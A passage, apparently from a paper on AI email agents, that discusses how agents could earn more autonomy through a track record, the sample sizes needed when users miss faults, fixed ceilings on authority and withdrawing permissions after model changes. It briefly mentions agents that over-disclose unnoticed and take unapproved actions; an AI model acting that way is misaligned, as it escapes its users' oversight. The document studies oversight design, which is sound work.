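People usually give a new assistant more freedom after seeing good work, and an agent could earn it the same way. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants compared an agent to a new employee, whose intermediate steps they would want to see until several tasks had gone well. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents need approval for every job they submit. Its developers would relax this for a class of actions only after evidence that the agents could do them reliably without correction.

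This approach has a clear advantage over fixed rules because it uses evidence about this agent and this user. An agent with a true fault rate of 2% would have less than a 5% chance of sending 149 messages in a row without a fault, so a faultless record of that length would be good evidence that the rate is below 2%. At 40 messages a week, she could have that record in about four weeks.

That calculation assumes she notices every fault. If she catches 60% of them, she needs 249 messages without a visible fault to be equally sure. If she catches 20%, she needs 748, or about 19 weeks' worth. An agent that often discloses too much but never gets a date wrong could also build an excellent record, because disclosures are hard to notice. A provider would therefore do well to have someone carefully check a sample of past messages before it offers a user the option of giving the agent more autonomy.

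A record also applies only to the kind of message that produced it. Three hundred good calendar replies are weak evidence about complaints, and no evidence about whether a friend would want a condolence from an agent. A good record lowers q and may lower d, but it does not change L or the loss of authenticity. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes letting agents earn authority up to a fixed ceiling. For email, that ceiling could bar an agent from sending personal apologies by itself, however good its record.

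The agent may change too. A provider can replace the underlying model overnight, and the record then describes a system the user no longer has. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes withdrawing permissions automatically when measures of trust fall. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy that uses asymmetric thresholds to move an agent between levels of authority, so that its history affects how much it may do. For email, it makes sense to remove authority faster than the agent can regain it. In Oh and colleagues' study, participants lost more trust after one unapproved action than they regained when the agent started asking again, so an agent that gets permission to send a month too early may end up with less authority than one that waited.
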